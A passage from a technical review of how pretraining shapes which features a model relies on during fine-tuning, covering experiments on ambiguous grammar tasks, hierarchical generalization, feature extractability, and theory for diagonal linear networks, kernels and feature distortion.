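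Warstadt and colleagues used nine control tasks with unambiguous labels, one per feature, to test whether a model could learn each feature at all. They fine-tuned every model on these controls and on the 20 ambiguous tasks at all four levels of disambiguation, each at three learning rates. That is 3 × (9 + 20 × 4) = 267 runs per model and 3,471 in all.

### Small models can learn the linguistic features but favor the surface ones

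On the controls, most models scored near the maximum for most features, except that models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words did poorly on the adjective and control-construction tasks. For each model, Warstadt and colleagues left out the ambiguous tasks whose features it had failed to learn in the controls, meaning that it scored below 0.7 on the Matthews correlation.

All the models except the public one followed the surface features overall on the ambiguous tasks when they had no disambiguating examples. The table shows how many such examples it took to switch them to the linguistic features. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing among when it fills in a missing word, so lower is better.

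| Pretraining text | Weights | Perplexity | Share of disambiguating examples at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million words | 45 million | 134–153 | no full switch, even at 1% |
| 10 million words | 125 million | 10.8–11.6 | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million words | 125 million | 4.6–5.0 | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | 125 million | 3.8–4.3 | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | 125 million | not reported | partly switched at 0% |

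The fine-tuning data were the same in every row, so the change in behavior must come from the pretrained starting point. When the surface feature was the presence of "the", only the public model usually followed the linguistic feature without any disambiguating examples, even though the surface feature was perfectly correlated with the label.

The results varied considerably across feature pairings. The models had very little bias toward sentence length, and most followed the linguistic feature over length without any disambiguating examples. They had a strong bias toward title case. When title case competed with irregular verbs, the models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1% disambiguating examples to reliably adopt the verb rule, and the public model needed 0.1%. The models pretrained on 1 million words eventually abandoned title case in this task but never adopted the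 verb rule.

Warstadt and colleagues conclude that pretraining mainly teaches a model which features matter, since models can extract the features much earlier than they learn which ones matter. The controls support early extraction for irregular verbs and the form of the main verb, but support it less well for the other two features, which needed about 100 million words. Warstadt and colleagues had also dropped some candidate features because most models could not learn them. For example, only the public model could detect whether a sentence contained a pair of antonyms.

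The controls also measure accuracy after thousands of unambiguous examples, and Voita and Titov showed with random tags that similar accuracy can coexist with large differences in how quickly a probe learns a feature. A small model might pass the control for irregular verbs and still learn to detect title case from far fewer examples. If so, learning which features matter would largely mean making them easier to extract than competing features, which would fit the MDL results of Lovering and colleagues. Warstadt and colleagues did not measure each feature's description length as the amount of pretraining increased, so their experiment cannot separate the two accounts.

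Model size is a possible confound, but only in the first row. The models pretrained on 1 million words are about a third the size of the others, and their perplexity shows that they had barely learned to predict words. The comparison among models pretrained on 10 million to 1 billion words is cleaner because model size and text sources stay the same, though the number and size of the training steps vary. The last row is a single public model whose pretraining text also included news, web pages and stories, so the kind of text changed along with the amount. The levels of disambiguation are also coarse. The 10-million-word and 100-million-word models switched in the same interval although their perplexities differ by a factor of two, and a finer scale might have separated them.

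### Pretraining and hierarchical grammar

Mueller, Frank and colleagues (2022), in *Coloring the Blank Slate*, moved the question from labeling sentences to writing them. They used sequence-to-sequence models, which take in one text and produce another, and trained them to turn statements into yes-or-no questions. English speakers do this by moving the main auxiliary verb to the front. In simple sentences, the main auxiliary is also the first one, so a model can learn either rule from them. The rules differ when the subject contains a clause with its own auxiliary:

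| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Statement | My unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks has eaten. |
| Move the main auxiliary | Has my unicorn that hasn't amused the yaks eaten? |
| Move the first auxiliary | Hasn't my unicorn that amused the yaks has eaten? |

The first rule is hierarchical because it depends on which words belong together in a clause, while the second is linear because it depends only on word order. Mueller and colleagues trained models on 100,000 examples for which both rules gave the same answer, then tested them on 10,000 for which the rules gave different answers. A second task, turning active sentences into passive ones, had the same design. The model had to move the object to the front, and the linear rule was to move the second noun.

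They compared small networks trained from scratch with T5 and BART, which were pretrained to reconstruct damaged text, and with their multilingual versions, mT5 and mBART. Every model scored at least 95% on ordinary English test sentences. The table shows how often each model moved the correct word in the distinguishing English sentences.

| Model | Pretrained | Questions | Passives |
|---|---|---|---|
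| LSTM, 1 layer | no | 11% | 5% |
| Transformer, 1 layer | no | 7% | 4% |
| T5 | yes | 87% | 100% |
| BART | yes | 96% | 100% |
| mT5 | yes | 99% | 100% |
| mBART | yes | 59% | 80% |
| T5 with randomized weights | no | 48% at best | 25% at best |
| BART with randomized weights | no | 40% at best | 30% at best |

The small networks followed the linear rule in nearly all of their errors. But they were also much smaller and shallower than the pretrained ones, so Mueller and colleagues retrained the large models from random weights, for up to 500 passes over the data instead of 10. Even the retrained models' best scores during this training were well below the averages of most of the pretrained models. The architecture alone therefore does not produce the hierarchical preference. The retrained models did not consistently follow the linear rule either, and Mueller and colleagues suspect that networks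 of this size would need far more data to settle on any rule.

These results indicate that pretraining on ordinary text can give a network without built-in grammatical trees a preference for hierarchical generalization. They qualify an earlier finding in *Does syntax need to grow on trees?* (2020), which compared networks trained from scratch. In that comparison, only a model built around the correct grammatical tree of each sentence generalized hierarchically on more than one task.

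mT5's pretraining text probably contained very few statements next to matching questions that distinguish the two rules, so it is unlikely to have supplied the answer directly. Mueller and colleagues checked a sample of 118.3 million English sentences from that text. They found 13 neighboring pairs in which a statement and a question with two auxiliaries were otherwise the same, and both rules fit all 13. They then multiplied the frequency of such pairs by the frequency of subjects with the right kind of clause, and estimated that mT5's entire English pretraining might have contained about two distinguishing pairs. The estimate assumes that the two frequencies are independent, but even if it is wrong by a factor of a hundred, such pairs would be very rare.

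Mueller and colleagues fine-tuned mT5 on English passives and on German sentences that it only had to copy, then tested it on forming German passives. It moved the object to the front, but it did not change the grammatical cases or move the main verb to the end, as German requires. Fine-tuning seems to have taught it the steps for forming an English passive. The ability to find the object of a sentence carried over to German, so it probably came from pretraining.

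### The kind of text matters as well as the amount

T5 and BART were pretrained on far more text than a child hears, so it was still unclear how much text the preference requires and what kind. In *How to Plant Trees in LMs*, Mueller and Linzen (2023) pretrained T5-style models on different sources and fine-tuned them all on the same question and passive tasks. The smallest source was CHILDES, a collection of 5 million words that adults spoke to children. The others were Wikipedia, Simple Wikipedia (an edition with a limited vocabulary and shorter sentences) and C4, a large collection of web pages.

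With 5 million words of child-directed speech, the models moved the correct auxiliary in 73% of the distinguishing questions. Simple Wikipedia and C4 took 100 million words to get well above half, and ordinary Wikipedia took a billion. Combining sources did not help:

| Pretraining text | Words | Correct auxiliary |
|---|---|---|
| Child-directed speech | 5 million | 73% |
| C4 | 100 million | 67% |
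| C4 and child-directed speech | 105 million | 60% |
| Wikipedia | 100 million | 27% |
| Wikipedia and child-directed speech | 105 million | 20% |

Mueller and Linzen offer two reasons why simple language might work better. A smaller vocabulary means each word recurs in more contexts, which makes it easier to learn how words of its kind behave, and short sentences make the grammatical structure clearer. They did not separate these two effects. They suspect that mixing failed because the styles were too different, and they propose, but did not try, pretraining on the simple text first and then on the larger corpus.

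The size of the advantage is less certain than its direction. Mueller and Linzen pretrained each configuration only once, so the five fine-tuning runs behind each figure do not measure how much results would vary between pretraining runs. They also chose the pretraining length at which the models trained on child-directed speech did best on these same tasks, then used that length for Wikipedia. This favors child-directed speech, though they did tune the vocabulary size separately for each corpus. The passive task does not help determine the size of the advantage because nearly all the models pretrained on 100 million words or more, and the one trained on child-directed speech, scored close to 100% on it.

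The results also show how much model size can matter. With the same 10 million words of Wikipedia, a model with 23 million weights scored 7% on questions, one with 75 million scored 46%, and one with 268 million scored 26%. Among public versions of T5 all pretrained on about 34 billion words of web text, removing layers lowered accuracy more than narrowing them did. Researchers who enlarge the model as they add text could therefore mistake an effect of the architecture for an effect of the text.

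*Different Corpora, Different Skills?* (2026) notes that earlier small-model studies often changed the budget, the tokenizer (the program that splits text into pieces) or the evaluation along with the corpus. With a matched procedure, models pretrained on the BabyLM 2026 corpus did consistently better on BLiMP, a test of grammatical knowledge, while models pretrained on text from Britannica often did better at keeping track of the things a text describes. We would expect this difference in relative strengths if pretraining text affects extractability. But these skill tests do not show which of two rules a model would adopt from ambiguous labels.

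None of these experiments changed only how easily a model could extract one feature. More or better-suited text tends to improve a model in general. Among the public T5 versions, accuracy on the question task had a rank correlation of 0.67 with how well the model predicted text, so another property of better models might explain both. Experiments that add text on one subject to pretraining, such as documents about AI behavior, come closer to changing a single feature.

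### What makes a feature easy to extract

Smaller artificial experiments allow more control than language corpora do. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) trained image classifiers on pictures of shapes, each with a color and a texture. They measured extractability, which they call decodability, by training a linear probe on the network's activations. Even before training, with random weights, a probe recovered color best, then shape, then texture.

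The next experiment trained networks on pictures in which two features each always predicted the label. When the features were color and shape, the trained network represented color almost perfectly and shape much less well, in some layers worse than before training. When they were shape and texture, it represented shape better. In both cases, training strengthened the feature that had been easier to recover from the initial random weights. This matches what the extractability hypothesis predicts for fine-tuning, although these networks started from random weights.

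A network can rely more on an easy feature than on a harder one that is more reliable. In a second experiment, the inputs were lists of 32 binary digits. One half of each list contained a feature that a single linear layer can read off, and the other half contained one that requires an exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of two digits is 1. The harder feature matched the label 90% of the time, but the network already relied more on the easier one when that feature matched only 80% of the time. The harder feature was then difficult to recover from the last hidden layer, even with a nonlinear probe. Hermann and Lampinen warn that pretraining may similarly weaken features that a later task will need.

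Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, separated the two influences explicitly. Predictivity is how often a feature indicates the correct label, and availability is their word for extractability. They generated inputs

$$x=\alpha_s z_s w_s+\alpha_c z_c w_c,$$

where $z_s$ is the value of the shortcut feature, $z_c$ the value of the core feature, and $w_s$ and $w_c$ are random directions in a space of 100 dimensions. Raising $\alpha_s$ makes the shortcut more available without changing how well it predicts the label. They then compared each network's reliance on the shortcut with that of the statistically best classifier, which uses both features in proportion to what they reveal about the label.

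When both features were right 90% of the time, networks favored the more available one. With a large enough difference in availability, they favored a shortcut that was less predictive than the core feature. The effect grew with depth. Linear networks showed little of it, but adding one nonlinear hidden layer was enough to produce it.

Their theory explains the difference for very wide networks with one hidden layer. Let $a_i$ be the amplification of feature $i$ and $\mu_i$ the distance of each class's average from zero along that feature, which rises with predictivity. Let $\zeta_i$ measure how sensitive the network's output is to feature $i$. In a linear network, the two sensitivities are always equal. In a network with the common ReLU nonlinearity, which replaces negative numbers with zero,

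$$|\zeta_1|-|\zeta_2| = C\,(a_1^2\mu_1^2-a_2^2\mu_2^2),\qquad C>0.$$

The network favors the feature with the larger product of availability and predictive strength $\mu$. A feature that is right 90% of the time has $\mu=1.28$, and one that is right 85% of the time has $\mu=1.04$, so the network should favor the weaker feature once it is about 1.24 times as available as the stronger one. The derivation approximates the nonlinearity and assumes that each class is tightly clustered, so it is more reliable about which feature the network favors than about how strongly it favors it.

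The same pattern appeared in photographs. Hermann and colleagues trained networks to classify birds in a dataset where the background, land or water, often matched the type of bird. The networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the bird type. Making the bird larger, removing patches of the background or removing its color each raised accuracy on pictures where the background didn't match the bird. Networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, behaved similarly.

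In *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) extended experiments on networks learning one task by adding a second stage, in which a new task builds on what the network has already learned. They first trained networks to report two independent features, each with its own output. The easy feature was the value of a single input digit, and the hard one was whether the sum of four other digits was odd. The networks learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for far more of the variation in the last hidden layer, and it was the only one visible in a plot of the two main directions of variation.

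Lampinen and colleagues then trained new classifiers on these representations, with labels that both features predicted equally well. When the features were only weakly predictive, the classifiers used both about equally. As the features became more predictive, both linear and nonlinear classifiers relied increasingly on the easy one. The first stage of training had taught both features with perfect accuracy, but the resulting representations still favored the easy feature in the second stage.

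Frequency and learning order also affected how much of the representation a feature took up. Features present in half of the training examples took up more than equally complex features present in a tenth. When the networks learned the hard feature first, the gap between the hard and easy features narrowed, though the easy feature still dominated. Order and frequency may help explain how RoBERTa came to disregard a cue as simple as the word "the". If only complexity mattered, more text should not have helped. But predicting missing words gives a model constant practice with verb forms and sentence structure and little reason to track whether "the" occurs anywhere in a sentence. Nobody has tested this explanation on the RoBERTa models.

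A feature's simplicity, or how early a network learns it, is an imperfect guide to how strongly the trained network represents it. Lampinen and colleagues found that ResNets, a family of image networks with connections that skip layers, learned color first and shape last, yet represented shape most strongly. This bias reversed when the images contained several objects and the network had only two possible answers. Simple networks trained with one common optimizer and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, ended up slightly favoring the hard feature.

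## Theory: how a pretrained starting point selects among solutions

The experiments show that pretraining changes which rule a model learns from ambiguous labels, but not how it does so. Researchers can work this out exactly in very small networks.

Suppose a dataset has a single training example with a spurious feature $x_s=1$, a target feature $x_t=1$, and the label 1. A linear model outputs $b_sx_s+b_tx_t$, with learned weights $b_s$ and $b_t$. Every pair of weights with $b_s+b_t=1$ has zero training loss, including (1, 0), which uses only the spurious feature, and (0, 1), which uses only the target feature.

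Gradient descent stops when the error reaches zero, so where it stops depends on where it started. If the weights $b_s$ and $b_t$ both start at 0, each step raises them equally and they end at 0.5 each. If $b_s$ starts at 0.5 and $b_t$ at 0, they end at 0.75 and 0.25. Two models with the same architecture, data and final loss can therefore give different answers on an input that has only one of the features, solely because they started from different weights.

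In a network with more than one layer, the starting weights also determine how quickly training can raise the influence of each feature.

### Diagonal linear networks

Anguita, Locatello and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of How Pretraining Shapes Inductive Bias in Fine-Tuning*, worked out this effect for diagonal linear networks. In these networks each input coordinate, which stands for one feature, has its own path of two weights. Feature $d$ passes through a first-layer weight $w_d$ and then a second-layer weight $v_d$, and contributes $w_dv_dx_d$ to the output. A duplicate path with a minus sign lets a feature's total weight be negative or start at exactly zero:

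$$b_d=w_d^+v_d^+-w_d^-v_d^-.$$

The output is $\sum_d b_dx_d$, so the network can only represent linear functions. But training adjusts the $w$'s and $v$'s instead of adjusting $b_d$ directly, and this changes which linear function the network learns.

The network first learns a pretraining task perfectly, which gives each feature a pretrained weight $a_d$. Anguita and colleagues then reset every second-layer weight $v_d$ to the same value $\gamma$. They also add the two paths' first-layer weights and give both paths the sum, $w_d$. The network now outputs zero for every input, but its first layer still carries information from pretraining. Finally, they fine-tune by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, until the network fits every training example.

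Suppose $\gamma=0$. The output then changes in proportion to $w_d$ when $v_d$ changes, and the gradient that adjusts $v_d$ is also proportional to $w_d$. The total weight $b_d$ therefore starts to grow in proportion to $w_d^2$. With a nonzero $\gamma$, the rate is proportional to

$$S_d=w_d^2+\gamma^2,$$

which we can call the feature's starting strength. It is the closest thing in this model to extractability, since a feature with four times the strength gains weight four times as fast from the same training signal. Solving the equations of gradient flow for the whole of fine-tuning gives

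$$b_d=S_d\sinh(2R_d).$$

Here $R_d$ is the total signal that feature $d$ has received, which is the error on each training example times the feature's value there, summed over training. For small $R_d$, sinh is nearly linear, so the final weights depend heavily on starting strength. For large $R_d$, sinh grows exponentially, so a feature with a stronger signal can overtake one that started stronger. A feature that starts with a hundredth of another's strength catches up once its $R_d$ is about 2.3 higher.

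The main theorem of Anguita and colleagues describes the endpoint. Among all the weights that fit the fine-tuning data, gradient flow reaches the ones that minimize

$$Q(b)=\sum_d\frac{S_d}{2}\left[1-\sqrt{1+\frac{b_d^2}{S_d^2}}+\frac{b_d}{S_d}\,\mathrm{arcsinh}\frac{b_d}{S_d}\right].$$

Nobody adds this penalty to the training objective. It is a case of implicit regularization, and pretraining enters it only through the starting strengths:

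$$w_d^2=c\,(1+\lambda)\left(1+\sqrt{1+(a_d/c)^2}\right).$$

The absolute scale $c$ measures how large the weights were before pretraining. The relative scale $\lambda$ runs from −1 to 1 and is positive when the first layer started larger than the second. When $c$ is tiny, $w_d^2$ is close to $(1+\lambda)|a_d|$, so a feature's starting strength is proportional to its pretrained weight.

### Lazy and rich limits

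In extreme cases the penalty reduces to one of three simpler ones.

| Regime | Penalty | Does pretraining matter? | Example of when it arises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | $\sum_d\lvert b_d\rvert$, the ℓ1 norm | no | $\lambda$ near −1 and $\gamma$ near 0 |
| Lazy | $\sum_d b_d^2/\lvert a_d\rvert$ | yes | $c$ near 0 and $\lambda$ near 1 |
| Lazy | $\sum_d b_d^2$, the squared ℓ2 norm | no | very large $c$ or $\gamma$ |

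In lazy training, the first-layer weights barely move, and the network fits the data by reweighting the features it already has. In rich training, these weights change a lot, so the network reshapes its representation for the task. Woodworth and colleagues showed that diagonal networks trained on a single task minimize the ℓ2 norm when they start from large weights and the ℓ1 norm when they start from small ones.

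The two norms lead to different solutions. A weight of 1 on one feature gives a sum of squares of 1, while a weight of 0.1 on each of ten features gives only 0.1. Minimizing the ℓ2 norm therefore tends to spread weight over many features. The ℓ1 norm is the same for both choices, and with enough varied data, the solution that minimizes it has few nonzero weights. The weighted version in the second row penalizes a feature less if pretraining gave it a large weight.

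### Two features that always occur together

Suppose pretraining gave the spurious feature a weight of 4 and the target a weight of 1, and that every fine-tuning example has either both features, with label 1, or neither, with label 0. In the lazy regime that uses pretraining, the network minimizes

$$\frac{b_s^2}{4}+b_t^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad b_s+b_t=1.$$

Substituting $b_t=1-b_s$ and setting the derivative to zero gives $b_s/2=2(1-b_s)$, so $b_s=0.8$ and $b_t=0.2$. A new input with only the spurious feature gets an output of 0.8, and one with only the target feature gets 0.2. With a cutoff of 0.5, the network classifies both by the spurious feature. If the pretrained weights were swapped, the network would learn the target feature from the same labels. Lovering and colleagues similarly found that models adopted the target feature without any disambiguating examples in the grammar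 tasks where it was the easier feature.

The ℓ1 penalty equals 1 for every split from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it doesn't determine the split on its own. The exact formula does, because features that always occur together receive the same signal $R$, so their final weights have the same ratio as their starting strengths. As long as $c$ is tiny and $\gamma$ is zero, the split stays at 0.8 and 0.2 however close the network comes to the ℓ1 limit.

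The preference weakens when the reset second layer is large compared with what pretraining left behind. With a very small $c$ and $\lambda=0$, the strengths are $4+\gamma^2$ and $1+\gamma^2$. At $\gamma=1$ the split is 0.71 and 0.29, and at $\gamma=10$ it is 0.51 and 0.49.

### Why one counterexample is not enough in practice

If we add one example that has only the spurious feature and is labeled 0, fitting it requires $b_s=0$, which forces $b_t=1$. So at convergence, a single counterexample makes the network follow the target feature, regardless of pretraining. But in the experiments with ambiguous labels, trained networks needed many more counterexamples, and sometimes never switched to the target feature.

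Part of the explanation is that training stops after a finite time. Suppose one training example in 1,000 is a counterexample and the rest have both features. The network quickly reaches weights near 0.8 and 0.2, because nearly every example pushes $b_s+b_t$ toward 1. From there only the counterexample pushes $b_s$ down, and its gradient has a weight of only 1/1,000 in the average. Under gradient flow, $b_s$ takes about 600 times as long to fall below 0.5 as the network took to fit the other examples to within 1%. Meanwhile the average squared error is only about 0.0006, so a developer watching the loss could reasonably stop. If one example in 100 were a counterexample, the wait would be about a tenth as long.

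Extractability also matters again when training time is finite. The speed of the switch is roughly proportional to the share of counterexamples multiplied by $S_sS_t/(S_s+S_t)$. If the spurious feature is much stronger than the target, this is close to the share multiplied by $S_t$, so when the target is harder to extract, the model needs more counterexamples to switch within a fixed amount of training. The grammar tasks fit this only partly, since the target's extractability predicted almost nothing for RoBERTa and GPT-2.

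Real networks can also fit counterexamples without giving up the shortcut. Suppose each counterexample has some feature of its own, such as an unusual word, with a pretrained weight of 4. The network can keep a positive $b_s$ and cancel it with a negative weight on that word. Minimizing the lazy penalty with $n$ such counterexamples gives

$$b_s=\frac{4}{n+5}.$$

Even if training runs forever, one counterexample lowers $b_s$ only from 0.8 to 0.67, three lower it to 0.5, and eleven lower it to 0.25. BERT had a similar alternative on MNLI in the second shortcut about negation.

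### The trade-off between sparsity and reuse

If a fine-tuning task depends on only a few of the features from pretraining, the ideal penalty would strongly favor both using few features and using pretrained ones. Anguita and colleagues measure these preferences separately. The ℓ-order is the percentage by which a feature's penalty grows when its final weight grows by 1%. It is 1 for the ℓ1 norm, which favors sparse solutions, and 2 for the ℓ2 norm. Pretraining dependence is the percentage change in the penalty when the feature's pretrained weight grows by 1%. It is −1 when doubling the pretrained weight halves the penalty, and 0 when the pretrained weight doesn't affect the penalty.

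An ℓ-order of 1 and a pretraining dependence of −1 would be ideal, but no initialization achieves both. Doubling both $b_d$ and $S_d$ doubles each term of the penalty $Q$, so the ℓ-order and the response to $S_d$ must add up to 1. When the ℓ-order is 1, the response to $S_d$ is zero, and so is the pretraining dependence, because pretraining influences the penalty only through $S_d$. Since $S_d$ grows at most in proportion to the pretrained weight, the ℓ-order and the pretraining dependence always add up to between 1 and 2.

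A fourth regime, between the extremes, is rich and still depends on pretraining. The table lists the formulas' values for a feature whose final weight equals its pretrained weight, with a tiny $c$ and $\gamma=0$.

| Relative scale $\lambda$ | Starting strength ÷ pretrained weight | ℓ-order | Pretraining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.99 | 1.96 | −0.96 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.89 | −0.89 |
| −0.9 | 0.1 | 1.43 | −0.43 |
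| −0.99 | 0.01 | 1.23 | −0.23 |

The change is gradual. Even when pretraining leaves a feature with a hundredth of the strength, the network is still somewhat biased toward using it.

Lippl and Lindsey (2023), in *Inductive biases of multi-task learning and finetuning*, had already found this intermediate regime, which they call nested feature selection. They studied the case in which the weights before pretraining are infinitesimally small, where the two measures add up to exactly 1. They also found that, in diagonal networks, fine-tuning has a stronger bias toward reuse than training on both tasks at once, because it penalizes features that the other task didn't use more heavily relative to shared features.

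In ReLU networks, a feature can also change direction during fine-tuning. Lippl and Lindsey derived the penalty for this case by assuming that training finds the smallest weight change, and checked its predictions in simulations. Fine-tuning helped even when the new task's features were only similar to the pretrained ones, with a cosine similarity of 0.9. Training on both tasks at once helped in that case only when data were scarce.

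The regime that generalizes best depends on the task. Anguita and colleagues predicted the error on new data with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics that often gives correct answers but lacks a general proof, and checked the predictions by training networks with 5,000 features. A tenth of the features mattered in pretraining. When the fine-tuning task used the same features, the lazy regime that depends on pretraining did best. When the task used a small subset of them, the intermediate regime did best, and when it used entirely different features, a network close to the ℓ1 limit did. If pretraining had too little data to learn its own task well, a negative $\lambda$ could help even when both tasks used the same features, because it let the network correct features that pretraining had learned badly.

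### Tests in deeper networks

To see whether the same settings matter in a realistic network, Anguita and colleagues pretrained ResNet-18, an 18-layer image classifier, on 98 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs. They then fine-tuned it to tell the other two classes apart. They report choosing the classes at random 50 times, though their appendix gives 30 random seeds per plot. To vary the relative scale, they multiplied the initial weights of everything before the last stage by a constant $\kappa$. A $\kappa$ below 1 corresponds to a negative $\lambda$.

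Smaller-than-usual values of $\kappa$ improved accuracy after fine-tuning, as the theory predicts for a task that needs only some of the pretrained features. These values did not always rank in the same order, and the differences among them were not statistically significant. Larger initial weights throughout the network lowered accuracy, while smaller final-layer weights at the start of fine-tuning raised it for intermediate amounts of data. The benefit of a small $\kappa$ persisted with another optimizer, with a split of 60 and 40 classes, and with fine-tuning on photographs of house numbers.

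They also looked for signs of the intermediate regime in the representation. If fine-tuning selects a subset of the pretrained features, the activations should vary along fewer directions afterward, and nearly all of those directions should come from the pretrained network. They found this pattern in the last layer for each of the scaling changes.

Another test used modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around as on a clock. A one-layer transformer learned to add and multiply pairs of numbers modulo 33, 145 and 194. Anguita and colleagues then fine-tuned it on addition with nine moduli. Three were the same as before, three shared prime factors with them (55, for example, shares 5 with 145 and 11 with 33), and three had only new prime factors. Smaller initial embedding weights generally lowered the error. The moduli with only new prime factors were noticeably harder, as we would expect if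 the network reuses what it learned about each prime.

Lippl and Lindsey had tried the simpler change of shrinking all the weights after pretraining. This improved ResNet-18 but made a vision transformer worse. The vision transformer already showed signs of nested feature selection without any rescaling, so ordinary transformers may start fine-tuning in the intermediate regime. However, this evidence comes from one small model on one kind of task, and their theory for shallow networks doesn't explain why the two architectures differ.

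These tests all measure accuracy on new data from the fine-tuning task, and none had ambiguous labels with a competing shortcut. They therefore support the claim that initialization affects feature reuse, but they don't test the prediction that a network splits its reliance between features according to their pretrained strength.

### What the theory leaves out

The theory's most important limit is that it resets the second layer. This assumption fits BERT-style classifiers fairly well, because developers put a new head on the pretrained network. But a language model fine-tuned to follow instructions or refuse requests keeps its output layer and already gives some answer to every prompt. The theory sets the starting output to zero, so it can't show how the model's existing answers affect what fine-tuning teaches. Anguita and colleagues note that without their rebalancing of the two paths,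 the network would also be biased toward keeping each feature's sign from pretraining. A similar bias could matter when developers fine-tune a model to reverse a behavior.

The rebalancing step also matters more than it appears to. Anguita and colleagues attribute the effect of a negative $\lambda$ to the first layer being comparatively small after pretraining. That holds when $c$ is large, but their simulations mostly use $c=0.001$. For a feature with a pretrained weight of 4, solving the pretraining equations with $\lambda=0$ gives first-layer weights of 2.0 and almost 0 on the two paths. With $\lambda=-0.99$, the weights are 1.51 and −1.31. The first layer still encodes the feature strongly, but the weights nearly cancel when the rebalancing step adds them, leaving 0.20. Ordinary networks have no such step, so a small $\kappa$ may help ResNet-18 for a different reason than in the theory.

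The features in diagonal networks are also fixed in advance, one per coordinate, whereas a language model learns its own features and mixes many of them in the same activations. Because each feature has a separate path, these networks can't show feature distortion either. In a 2026 talk with the same title as the paper, co-author Dominé lists as open questions whether researchers can measure the ℓ-order and pretraining dependence in large networks, and whether the trade-off holds there.

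### The kernel account of language-model fine-tuning

Another line of theory keeps the real network and simplifies the training. If fine-tuning changes the weights $\theta$ only slightly from their pretrained values $\theta_0$, a first-order approximation describes the output:

$$f(x;\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot(\theta-\theta_0).$$

The approximate model is linear in the weight changes, and its features are the gradients $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$, which pretraining has fixed. The neural tangent kernel $K(x,x')=\nabla f(x;\theta_0)\cdot\nabla f(x';\theta_0)$ determines how far a training step on input $x'$ moves the output on input $x$. In a diagonal network with $\gamma=0$, this kernel is $2\sum_d w_d^2x_dx'_d$ at the start of fine-tuning, with the factor of 2 coming from each feature's two paths. With strengths of 4 and 1, a step on an example with both features moves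 the output on a spurious-only input four times as far as on a target-only input, which again leads to 0.8 and 0.2.

In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) studied when the kernel description fits real fine-tuning. Their theory covers prompt-based fine-tuning, in which the model fills in a masked word. For a film review, the prompt might add "It was" and a blank, and the model chooses between "great" and "terrible". If a sufficiently wide pretrained model already does this well, fine-tuning only needs to change it slightly, and the kernel description holds. A new head with random weights breaks this condition because the model can't do the task at the start. The kernel description therefore suits models that keep their pretrained output layer rather than resetting it.

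Malladi and colleagues tested RoBERTa on 14 tasks, with 16 or 64 training examples per label. In 12 tasks, a classifier built from the kernel consistently reached at least 90% of the performance of fine-tuning. In 8 tasks, fine-tuning behaved as the kernel account predicts. The researchers chose the thresholds for this second result by hand, and the thresholds were lenient. For example, the linear approximation had to recover only half of the improvement from fine-tuning.

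The kernel account fits worst on some of the tasks that matter most for studying shortcuts. With 64 examples per label, fine-tuning reached 89.7% accuracy on a sentiment task and the kernel reached 89.2%, but on MNLI, an entailment task, fine-tuning reached 68.7% and the kernel only 60.4%. Malladi and colleagues suspect the prompt is the cause, because it joins the two sentences with the word "Maybe" for neutral pairs, which produces ungrammatical text. They also call the training behavior on entailment tasks a "deeper mystery".

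They also proved that when full fine-tuning with plain gradient descent follows the kernel account, training only low-rank adapters gives nearly the same kernel, provided their rank is high enough. Under those conditions, switching to adapters should not change which of two features the model learns to rely on.

Later work disagrees about how often the conditions hold. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes language-model fine-tuning as close to linear, citing Malladi and colleagues and a 2025 paper by Ren and Sutherland. In *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models*, Rahimi Afzal, Esmaeilbeig and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning is not necessarily linear, and point out that the 2022 results already included exceptions. They add a penalty to the loss that pulls the weights back toward their pretrained values. With a penalty of strength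 $\rho$, their bound on how far the weights can move after training time $t$ is proportional to $(1-e^{-\rho t})/\rho$, which levels off, whereas without the penalty the bound grows in proportion to $t$. Too strong a penalty hurts performance on the new task. The kernel account therefore has the weakest support for long fine-tuning without such a penalty.

*Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that while a large language model was being fine-tuned, its kernel changed in size but stayed very stable in direction. This suggests that the model mainly amplifies features it had at the start and learns few new ones. If so, the kernel at the start of fine-tuning should indicate which features will gain influence fastest. The study uses this initial kernel to choose training data, but nobody appears to have used it to predict which of two competing rules a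 large model will adopt.

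## Full fine-tuning and feature distortion: a theorem and its tests on shifted data

Ordinary networks send all their features through one shared head, unlike the diagonal networks that Anguita and colleagues analyzed. When full fine-tuning adjusts that head to fit the training inputs, it also changes the output for every other input, including inputs whose features fine-tuning has not changed. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (2022) that this can make full fine-tuning less accurate than linear probing on out-of-distribution inputs, even though it usually does better in-distribution.

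### How the head and the features come apart

Their theory covers a network with two linear layers. A matrix $B$ turns the input $x$ into features $Bx$, and the head, a list of weights $v$, combines the features into the output $v^\top Bx$. For a training example with label $y$, the gradient of the squared error with respect to $B$ is

$$2\,(v^\top Bx-y)\,v\,x^\top.$$

Because of the factor $x^\top$, a training step changes the features $B$ computes only for inputs that have a component along $x$. If an input is perpendicular to all the training inputs, its features never change. Updates to the head can still change the prediction for such an input, since the head acts on the features of every input.

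The smallest example has two input numbers and one feature. Suppose the correct label is $x_1+x_2$, and pretraining has found the right feature, $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$ with $w_1=w_2=1$. The network multiplies this feature by a head $v$. The only fine-tuning example is the input (1, 0) with label 1. The out-of-distribution test is the input (0, 1), whose correct label is also 1.

Linear probing can change only $v$. It sets $v=1$ to fit the training example, and the output for (0, 1) is then also 1.

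Full fine-tuning changes $v$ and $w_1$ together, while $w_2$ stays at 1 because $x_2$ is zero in the training example. Under gradient flow,

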